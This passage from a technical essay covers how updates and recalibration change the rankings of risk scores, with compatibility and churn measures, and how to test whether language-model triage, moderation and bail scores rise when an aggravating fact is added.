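Isotonic recalibration creates ties where the observed rate falls as the score rises. For example, it turned the default rates of the lender's four groups from 10, 40, 20 and 24% into 10, 28, 28 and 28%. With 100 borrowers in each group, this raises the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.59, counting a tie as half right. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023) prove in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* that isotonic regression never lowers the AUROC on the data used to fit it.

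Ties can lower the AUROC on new data. If the 40% was bad luck and the true rates are 10, 20, 25 and 35%, the original order has an AUROC of 0.64 on new borrowers, and the tied scores have 0.59. Recalibration can also leave few distinct values, and *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) gives an example with ten. A team that needs a ranked list can avoid the problem by sorting on the raw score and showing staff the recalibrated probability.

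### Backwards trust compatibility

Forbidding all reversals also rules out better rankings, so researchers have looked for ways to measure how much an update disrupts. The first widely used measure concerns decisions rather than rankings. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor whose readmission model is right 95% of the time. She has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she continues to trust it on them.

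Their compatibility score, which later work calls backwards trust compatibility, is

$$C^{BT} = \frac{\text{number of cases that both versions classify correctly}}{\text{number of cases that the old version classifies correctly}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors.

They tested whether this matters with paid crowd workers, who had to decide whether objects were defective. An AI adviser was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a rule that workers could discover, such as always being wrong about blue squares. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and working out the answer without the adviser earned nothing. Always accepting therefore earned nothing on average, while a worker who knew the rule could earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised the adviser's accuracy to 85%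 for some workers. These workers did better when the update introduced no new errors, but when it made errors in new places, they did worse than workers whose adviser had not improved.

This is good evidence that an update can hurt people who have learned where a system fails, but much weaker evidence about doctors. The workers faced a simple rule and saw after every object whether they had been right. A doctor may wait weeks for an outcome and never find a pattern in the errors.

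Bansal and colleagues also measured the compatibility of ordinary retraining by fitting one model to 200 examples and a second to 5,000. For logistic regression predicting deaths in hospital, AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the compatibility score was only 0.40, meaning the new model misclassified 60% of the patients the old one had classified correctly. This low score is probably due more to the cut-off than to the model. If the old model was right on 70% of patients, the new one could have been right on at most 58%. A model with a better AUROC should not lose that much accuracy unless its cut-off is badly placed.

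### Rank-based compatibility and its lower bound

Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, object mainly to this dependence on cut-offs. In one of their examples, both versions rank every patient perfectly, yet $C^{BT}$ is ½, ¾ or 1 depending on where the new cut-off lies. Many hospitals also have no fixed cut-off, because the number of patients they can admit or review changes from day to day.

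They therefore count pairs. Let $i$ run over the patients without the bad outcome and $j$ over those with it, and let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ be 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Rank-based compatibility is

$$C^R = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}[f_{\text{old}}(x_i) < f_{\text{old}}(x_j)]\;\mathbb{1}[f_{\text{new}}(x_i) < f_{\text{new}}(x_j)]}{\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}[f_{\text{old}}(x_i) < f_{\text{old}}(x_j)]}.$$

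In the first section's example of two defaulters and three repayers, the score misordered one of six pairs. If a new version corrects that pair but places the other defaulter below one repayer, its AUROC is still 5/6. Four of the five pairs that the old version ordered correctly are still correct, so $C^R$ is 0.8.

The inequalities are strict, so a new tie counts as a broken pair. The lender's isotonic recalibration reversed no pairs and raised the AUROC. But of the 12,120 pairs that the old scores ordered correctly, only 7,560 are still in strict order, which gives a $C^R$ of 0.62.

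The two AUROCs limit how low $C^R$ can be. The new version misorders a share $1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{new}}$ of all pairs. In the worst case, the old version had ordered every one of them correctly. The share that both versions order correctly is then $\text{AUROC}_{\text{old}} - (1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{new}})$, and dividing by the share that the old version ordered correctly gives

$$C^R \;\ge\; \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{old}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{new}} - 1}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{old}}}.$$

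If the old version has an AUROC of 0.80 and the new one has an AUROC of 0.85, then out of 1,000 pairs the old version orders 800 correctly and the new one misorders 150. Even if all 150 are among the 800, the new version still orders 650 of those 800 correctly, so $C^R$ is at least 650/800, or about 0.81. Ötles and colleagues assume that the old version is better than chance and that the new one is at least as good. If the new one were worse, $C^R$ could not reach 1.

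If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the new version would correctly order 85% of the pairs that the old version ordered correctly, so $C^R$ would be about 0.85. A value of 0.90 is only a third of the way from there to 1. Ötles and colleagues say that nobody yet knows what counts as an excellent value.

### Training for compatibility

Ordinary training can't maximise $C^R$ directly. The number of correctly ordered pairs changes in jumps, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on it, and the gradient is zero. Ötles and colleagues replace each yes-or-no comparison with a smooth one. If $\Delta$ is the score of the patient with the bad outcome minus the score of the other, the comparison becomes

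$$\sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s\Delta}},$$

where the setting $s$ determines how sharp it is. With $s = 20$, a lead of 0.1 counts as 0.88, a tie as 0.5 and a deficit of 0.1 as 0.12. Putting these values into the formula for $C^R$ gives a smooth version $\tilde{C}^R$, and the training program minimises

$$\alpha\, L + (1-\alpha)\big(1 - \tilde{C}^R\big).$$

Here $L$ is the usual loss for predicted probabilities, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The old version's comparisons act as weights. A pair that it misordered by 0.1 counts about a seventh as much as one that it ordered correctly by 0.1. The second term still favors the correct order for both pairs, so it never encourages the new version to copy a mistake, but it gives less weight to correcting a mistake than to keeping a correct order.

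They tested this on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, by predicting death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a stay. They split 8,577 patients at random into 1,000 for the old model, 5,000 for the update and 2,577 for the final test, and repeated the procedure 40 times. All models were logistic regressions. Each old model got 150 ordinary candidate updates but only three for each value of $\alpha$, which gave ordinary training one advantage in the comparison. They chose among the candidates by a weighted sum of AUROC and $C^R$ on validation data.

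With equal weights in both training and model selection, $C^R$ was 0.966 with the new loss and 0.947 without it, a difference of 0.019 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.035). The share of correct pairs that the update broke fell from 5.3% to 3.4%, or by about a third. The difference in AUROC was −0.009 (interval −0.030 to 0.011).

Ötles and colleagues describe this as better compatibility without a significant loss of AUROC. They found the same for 57 of the 121 combinations of weights they tried. But the interval includes a loss of 0.03 as well as zero, and a loss of that size could be a large part of what an update gains.

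A larger study by Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, suggests that the compatibility loss does reduce AUROC. On 78,475 emergency visits, it lowered AUROC for predicting hospital admission by 0.012 (interval 0.0117 to 0.0131). Adding laboratory results had raised AUROC by 0.035 over plain retraining, so the compatibility loss removed about a third of the gain. For death or intensive care, it removed 0.003 of a 0.017 gain. The study tested fewer settings than Ötles and colleagues did, so better tuning might make these drops smaller.

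Nobody has tested whether clinicians work better with a more compatible ranking. Neither study included users, and the crowd experiment concerned decisions on single objects, not ranked lists. A nurse who works through a list from the top may not remember its order well enough to notice when a few per cent of the pairs switch order.

The measure also ignores pairs of patients with the same outcome. If 10% of patients die, only $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$ of pairs contain one patient who dies and one who survives. An update could change the order within the other 82% of pairs without affecting $C^R$. Staff don't know the outcomes when they read the list, so a swap between two future survivors may surprise them as much as any other. A team could instead count reversals among all pairs, which it could also do without waiting for outcomes.

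### Prediction churn

Engineers at Google met the same problem in products they retrain often. In *Launch and Iterate*, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues use "unnecessary churn" for changes that cancel out between versions, and note that it also makes it harder and more expensive to measure whether an update is a real improvement. Later work defines churn as the share of cases on which two versions make different predictions. In an example from *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), one version is 90% accurate and the next 91%. If the second version only corrects errors made by the first, churn is 1%. If the two versions never err on the same case, churn is 10 + 9 = 19%.

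Retraining can change a model's predictions even when the training data stay the same. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, refitted models of death within 30 days of a heart attack 100 times. In some runs they changed the training patients, and in others only the random starting weights and the order of the training steps. Neural networks often matched logistic regression on average performance, but their predictions for individual patients varied much more. For the networks, randomness in training alone could change a patient's predicted risk about as much as a completely new sample of training patients.

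One measure is the share of pairs of refits that disagree about whether to flag a patient at a given cut-off. If 30 of 100 refits flag a patient and 70 do not, 2,100 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, or 42%. Such a patient's treatment depends largely on which refit the hospital happened to release.

Boosted trees may also be unstable. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) compares models on 55 data sets. In its matched pairs, XGBoost was the more stable model only 15% of the time, the lowest figure of the five models ranked this way. These models predict quantities rather than risks. A monotonicity constraint might help by removing noisy dips, but it can't stop two cases from changing places if it doesn't determine which should score higher.

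There are three main ways to reduce churn:

- **Penalise new errors.** Bansal and colleagues add a second copy of the loss, multiplied by $\lambda$, for each case that the old version classified correctly. With $\lambda = 1$, an error there costs twice as much as one on a case that the old version already got wrong.
- **Imitate the old version.** Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, show that training under a limit on churn is equivalent to distillation with the old version as the teacher.
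- **Keep both versions.** Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, combine the predictions of the old and new models, and report less churn than with any existing method they compared.

The first two studies got different results with imitation. Bansal and colleagues found that it did worse than penalising new errors, because the new model copied the old one's poorly calibrated probabilities. Jiang and colleagues found that it worked well on many data sets. Bansal and colleagues trained their old models on only 200 examples, which may explain the difference, since imitation should work better when the old model is better.

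If two versions of a score are monotone, a weighted average of them with fixed weights is also monotone, and it preserves the order of any two cases that both versions rank the same way. A rule that switches between versions at a certain age, such as 65, could lower a patient's score at that birthday even if both versions rise with age.

Recent papers consider other kinds of stability. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) aims to preserve how confidently a classifier separates old categories when new ones are added, but warns that the model may then learn the new ones less well. *Robust Updating of a Risk Prediction Model by Integrating External Ranking Information* (2026) builds agreement with another model's ranking into the fit, using smoothed ranks for much the same reason as Ötles and colleagues. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for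 general insurance pricing* (2026) notes that models with different structures can make identical predictions. An update could therefore keep every customer in the same order but change the reasons an insurer gives them.

### When only some patients have the new data

Compatibility can be high overall even when scores change greatly for a small group. Siddappa and colleagues studied what happens when a hospital adds laboratory results to a score that previously used only vital signs and facts recorded on arrival. Three hours after arrival, 17% of patients had no laboratory results. Each version flagged the 20% of visits with the highest predicted chance of admission. The table shows how many of the patients later admitted were flagged.

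| Version | AUROC | Admitted patients without lab results on the list, % | All admitted patients on the list, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on the old features | 0.767 | 18.8 | 35.9 |
| Lab results added | 0.802 | 4.2 | 38.4 |
| Lab results added, with the compatibility loss | 0.790 | 11.3 | – |
| Lab results added to a frozen old score | 0.797 | 7.3 | – |
| Lab results added, separate cut-offs | 0.802 | 18.7 | 38.1 |

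The frozen version kept patients without results in their old order, so its compatibility within that group was perfect. These patients still lost most of their places on the list because patients with results moved past them. Using separate cut-offs for the two groups restored those places with almost no loss in overall performance. The same pattern appeared at a second hospital, where the list's share of admitted patients without results fell from 22.6% to 4.9%, and separate cut-offs brought it back to 22.4%.

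For patients without test results, the update's average prediction was closer to the actual admission rate. Of these patients, 22.7% were admitted, while the retrained version had predicted 33.9% and the update predicted 26.7%. Some of them had therefore ranked higher under the retrained version because it overestimated their risk. But the update was no better at ranking these patients against one another. Doctors may also order tests because they already expect to admit someone, and the score would then partly repeat their judgement. An early warning may be most useful for patients whom nobody has tested yet.

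### Does loyalty to the old order preserve its mistakes?

A new version that copies the old one has a $C^R$ of 1 and corrects nothing. Siddappa and colleagues therefore also report the share of the old version's misordered pairs that the new version corrects. Among patients without lab results, the plain update corrected 14.2% of these pairs, and the version with the compatibility loss corrected about 5.6%.

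Even a justified change to the ranking breaks pairs that the old version ordered correctly. Suppose one group of patients has a true risk of 30% and another 20%, and the old version ranks the second group higher. With 100 patients in each group, there are 2,400 pairs in which only the patient from the first group has the bad outcome, and 1,400 in which only the patient from the second does. An update that puts the groups in the right order fixes the 2,400 and breaks the 1,400, so its $C^R$ for pairs between these groups is 0. An update can have a $C^R$ of 1 and a higher AUROC in a finite test set, but in a large population where outcomes are uncertain, almost every improvement to the ranking breaks some correct pairs.

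Requiring compatibility can also block the corrections that monotonicity constraints are meant to make. In the BOXIT data, patients with more advanced tumours had fewer recurrences. An unconstrained score that ranks these patients lower therefore orders many pairs correctly according to the recorded outcomes, and a constrained update that no longer ranks them lower would get some of those pairs wrong. A hospital that refused any update with a low $C^R$ could end up keeping the inverted effect of tumour stage.

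However, many reversals correct nothing. When Siddappa and colleagues retrained on the old features, the new version broke 4.0% of the correct pairs among patients without lab results and fixed 11.1% of the incorrect ones. The AUROC in this group was about 0.73, so the update broke roughly 2.9% of all pairs and fixed roughly 3.0%. These changes nearly cancelled out, so a hospital would have lost almost nothing by keeping these patients in their old order. Among patients with lab results, the update broke 5.8% of the correct pairs but fixed 34.5% of the incorrect ones, so keeping the old order would have lost most of the benefit.

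It therefore seems best to use compatibility to choose between updates that are about equally good, rather than as a condition for release. For each important group of cases, a team can report broken and fixed pairs side by side, along with the number of people who enter or leave the alert list. If the old version had a feature's direction wrong, fixing it will probably lower $C^R$, and the team should tell users about the change because they may have learned to rely on the old order.

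## What can be guaranteed when a language model produces the score?

A hospital can ask a language model to rate the urgency of a case from 1 to 5 based on a nurse's note, and a moderator can ask for a similar rating of how serious a threat is. The guarantees for trees and small networks require a fixed list of features with ordered values, so they don't carry over to these scores. For example, a boosting program can reject a split that would lower the risk score as missed payments increase. A language model takes in a sequence of words and word fragments, which have no such order, and the same words can raise or lower the risk depending on their neighbours, as in "chest pain" and "no chest pain". Making all the weights non-negative would not help, because the inputs have no order to preserve. Language models are also far too large for the solvers that can prove a small network monotone,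 so one can only test them.

### Adding one aggravating fact

For text, "worse" has to mean the result of an edit. Let $t$ be a text and $e(t)$ the same text with one aggravating fact added, such as another symptom, a prior offence or a further threat. The score $f$ passes the test if

$$f(e(t)) \ge f(t).$$

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gave such tests a general form. If two inputs are related in a known way, the correct outputs must also be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the correct outputs themselves. For example, if a model denies a defendant bail but would grant it if he had committed another felony, at least one of the two decisions is wrong, even if people disagree about which.

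One study asked two language models 50 questions about quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre record. Each question asked for forecasts for five years between 2025 and 2040. The study measured violations by $(1-\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the expected order, and called a violation strong if it exceeded 0.2. GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 42% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16%. These percentages leave out milder reversals, since swapping two neighbouring forecasts gives a value of 0.05.

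They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 defendants from the COMPAS data. For each defendant they wrote five versions with a worse record and five with a better one, changing the charge or the number of earlier offences. With the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) at zero, the decision moved in the wrong direction in at least one comparison for 78 defendants, or 5%. At most ten of these were switches between yes and no, and the rest involved an answer of "undecided". There were ten comparisons per defendant, so the rate per comparison could be as low as 0.5%.

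Fluri and colleagues think the rate was low because the records contained only a few features, which lets a model apply simple rules. They asked about bail instead of reoffending because it is plainly unfair for an extra crime to help someone get bail, but one more crime might not always raise the true chance of reoffending. Both models are now obsolete, though later studies use similar tests.

### When the edit changes more than the severity

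An added fact can change how one should read the rest of the text. Adding a cough to a sore throat makes a streptococcal infection less likely, because a cough suggests a virus, so a lower score may be correct. A threat to hit someone sounds less serious if the next sentence threatens to blow up the moon. The right reading also depends on the speaker. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) notes that a report of the "worst pain ever" can come from a hypochondriac with a minor ailment or from an accurate reporter in a critical state.

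The scale may also measure something other than severity. The Emergency Severity Index, a common triage scale, depends partly on how many resources a patient will probably need. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) warns that a move from level 3 to level 4 may therefore not mean the case is less urgent.

Editing a case's facts also changes its wording, and wording alone can change a model's prediction. Fluri and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Paraphrasing the fact to which the model gave the most weight flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. A direction test therefore needs a control in which the tester rewords the case without making it worse. *RadSEM* (2026), which tests ways of grading radiology reports, includes such a control. It makes the errors in a report more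 serious over five levels and swaps in random synonyms at every level.

Good pairs are hard to write. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used one language model to write 146 "ladders" of seven statements, each meant to be more desirable than the one before. Human reviewers picked out 35 ladders for revision. A second language model then checked all 146, and only 100 passed. This check may still miss the same errors that the models under test would miss.

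If nobody checks the pairs, many apparent failures will be false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) covers a wider family of tests that compare a model's outputs on related inputs. Its evaluators examined 967 reported violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026) reports false-positive rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the test and the task.

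### Sampled scores

A language model can give the same text different scores on different calls. Suppose a case gets a 3 with probability 60% and a 4 with probability 40%, and adding an aggravating fact changes these probabilities to 55% and 45%. The average score rises from 3.40 to 3.45, as it should. But if the hospital calls the model once for each version, the version with the aggravating fact gets the lower score with probability $0.40 \times 0.55 = 22\%$.

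The most likely score is 3 both times, so using it would hide the rise. *TrustJudge* (2025) proposes using the expected score instead, which keeps such differences. But a test of expected scores doesn't protect a patient whose score comes from a single call, so the hospital has to test the procedure it uses on patients.

A tester can separate chance from real violations by scoring the unedited text repeatedly and measuring how often the scores differ. Fluri and colleagues did this for paraphrased forecasting questions and found that randomness explained less than 20% of the strong violations. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) used a repeated pass in the same way when testing the effect of reversing the numbers on a grading scale while keeping the meaning of each level. None of the models it tested was fully immune to this change. The result of a direction test on a scale where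 5 is the worst may therefore not hold on one where 1 is the worst.

A language model can give wrong scores even with the randomness removed. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, found that nearly deterministic settings made a model's advice more reproducible, but the model still underestimated the urgency of cases with warning signs.

### Triage, moderation and graded choices

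The largest recent test with ordered texts measures preferences rather than risk. Ajayi and colleagues paired every statement on their 100 ladders with each of 30 fixed alternatives and asked models which they preferred, 20 times per pair. This gives 3,000 curves per model, each with seven points, and a curve should never fall from one point to the next.

| Model | Curves with no reversal, % | With reasoning turned on, % |
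|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |

Letting the model reason first helped at every size, but the largest model was not the most consistent. The criterion is strict because a single dip fails the whole curve. If the six steps of a curve failed independently, the best result would mean that about 5% of steps reversed, and the worst about 20%.

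Triage studies have found individual failures that look like monotonicity violations. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool with 60 case descriptions in 16 variants each. Half of the descriptions gave only symptoms and history, and the other half added findings such as laboratory results. One patient had type 1 diabetes and symptoms of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The tool sent him to the emergency department in all 16 responses when it had only his symptoms and history, but in only 11 of 16 when the description added blood results that confirmed the condition.

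This is one patient, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The added blood results were also not all worrying, since they included acceptable potassium and creatinine levels, which one response called reassuring. Overall, the added findings improved accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mainly because the tool stopped overestimating the urgency of minor complaints.

The tool's suicide safeguard failed a better-controlled test. When a patient described suicidal thoughts with a specific method, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses. It appeared in none after the researchers added normal laboratory results, which don't make such a patient safer. The recommended urgency stayed the same, so a test of the triage level alone would have missed the problem. In further cases, the banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for those who did, but these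 patients also differed in other ways.

Moderation studies mostly compare different texts at each level of severity. *BingoGuard* (2025) found that detection usually improves with severity, but three moderation models (WildGuard, LlamaGuard2 and LlamaGuard3) did best on the second-highest of its four levels. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a version of OpenAI's moderation tool classified 21 of 54 posts about suicidal thoughts as describing an attempt. Such results show that a tool confuses levels of severity, but they don't show whether a given post would score lower if it were made more severe.

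Some failures may come from the last step, in which the model turns its assessment into an answer. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) reports that capable models all ranked emergency patients well but differed in how much weight they gave to different errors. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations to distinguish emergencies from other cases. For a Qwen model, the AUROC was at least 0.999 just after the case description but only about 0.5 when the model chose its answer. For a smaller model, it fell only from about 0.96 to 0.87. A test that forces the model to pick a letter may therefore understate what it could do in another format, but a hospital that uses the letter format will still get the bad answers.

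A model can also pass the direction test by ignoring the added fact, because a tie is not a violation. This could happen in triage, where *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models kept relying on the patient's main complaint when evidence arrived in stages. A tester should therefore count ties as well as reversals. None of these triage and moderation studies adds aggravating facts one at a time and counts how often the score falls, so they give no violation rate to compare with the 5% for bail.

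### Extracting features first

A hospital or platform can use the language model only to extract features from the text and have a constrained model compute the score from them. The monotonicity guarantee does not cover the extraction step, or any other code that prepares the model's inputs, so a text that should get a higher risk score can still get a lower one.

Suppose a language model counts the threats in a message and records whether the sender mentions having a weapon. A scoring model then adds 2 points for each threat and 3 points for a weapon. A message with one threat and a mention of a gun scores 5. The sender adds a second threat, and the language model now counts two threats but labels the gun a figure of speech. The score falls to 4, although the scoring model is monotone in both features.

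Small errors in extraction can add up. If an edit should change one feature out of ten, and each of the other nine has an independent 2% chance of changing by mistake, at least one of them changes in $1 - 0.98^9 \approx 17\%$ of edits. Some, but not all, of these changes would lower the score.

Features extracted in a single call also influence one another. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 language models on 2,377 student essays and found that the separate marks for one essay reflected a common impression. Asking for each mark in a separate call roughly halved this effect across six cheaper models. Extracting each feature in a separate call should help in a similar way, but it multiplies the number of calls.

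The split design still helps in practice because staff can see which feature changed and compare it with the text. The test for extraction is also more specific than a test of the final score, because adding a prior offence should raise the number of offences by one and leave the other features unchanged.

A program can extend the guarantee to the whole pipeline when the only edit is adding sentences. It extracts features from each sentence separately and takes the highest value of each feature over all sentences, much as the MalSets malware detector does with text strings. Adding a sentence can then never lower a feature, so it can never lower the score. The program has to store the result for each sentence, because the language model might return a different one if called again. This method ignores context from other sentences. If one sentence mentions a gun and the next explains that it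 was a toy, the second sentence doesn't lower the weapon feature.

### Letting a language model build the score

A language model can also help build a risk score without scoring any cases itself. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* uses language models to build checklists that give each rule one point. In *Talking Trees*, Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 tools to build and edit a single decision tree over up to 20 rounds, at a cost of at most $0.30 per tree. The finished tree needs no further calls to the language model.

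In one experiment they listed the directed features in the prompt and asked for a monotone tree. They then varied those features for individual cases and computed an index equal to

$$1 - 2v,$$

where $v$ is the share of cases in which the tree broke the constraint at least once. An index of 1 means no violations, and 0 means that half of the cases had one.

| Data set | Ordinary tree | GPT-5 tree, asked for monotonicity | LightGBM with constraints |
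|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| COMPAS | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blog feedback | 0.74 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Loan default | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The request nearly eliminated violations, but at 0.99, about one case in 200 still had one. LightGBM's constraints rule out violations by construction. LightGBM limited to a single tree also performed slightly better on the three risk data sets, with AUROCs of 0.79, 0.72 and 0.70 against 0.77, 0.71 and 0.69 for GPT-5.

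Asking GPT-5 for a tree lets the user state other requirements in plain words, such as how to use a feature missing from the training data. A single tree is also easy to check exactly, so a team can ask for monotonicity, verify that the tree has it, and send the tree back if it doesn't.

### When the provider updates the model

Most operators use a language model that runs on another company's servers. If the provider changes the model, the operator's past direction tests no longer apply to the current score. The operator may not know about the change, because some model names are aliases that a provider can point to a new version.

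Sunkavalli measured how much scores change between named versions, using 977 Brazilian practice essays with marks from 0 to 1,000:

| Change of version | Average change in mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. After the second one, an essay that used to get 700 would get about 567 on average and fail at a pass mark of 600. The correlation with human marks rose only from 0.51 to 0.53, so an operator who monitored only that correlation would have missed the change.

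An operator can detect such shifts by scoring a fixed set of texts on a schedule. With 20 essays, this had at least an 86% chance of catching each shift except the one between the Opus versions, which needed about 100. Recalibrating on 100 essays with human marks removed the average shift after the Sonnet update. But neither step checks whether scores still move in the required direction when a text is aggravated. Average scores can stay the same while some pairs reverse, and recalibration with an increasing function corrects none of these reversals. The scheduled test should therefore also include pairs of original and aggravated texts, each scored several times.

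Fixing the model version by name helps only while the provider still offers that version. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, between the Portuguese and the English essays. An operator that runs a model with published weights on its own computers can keep the same version indefinitely, though it may have to accept a weaker model.

The split design limits the damage from updating the language model, because the constrained scoring model stays the same and remains monotone in the extracted features. But the new language model may extract those features differently. If it starts to count dropped charges as prior offences, a defendant's risk score can rise without any change in his record or in the scoring model.
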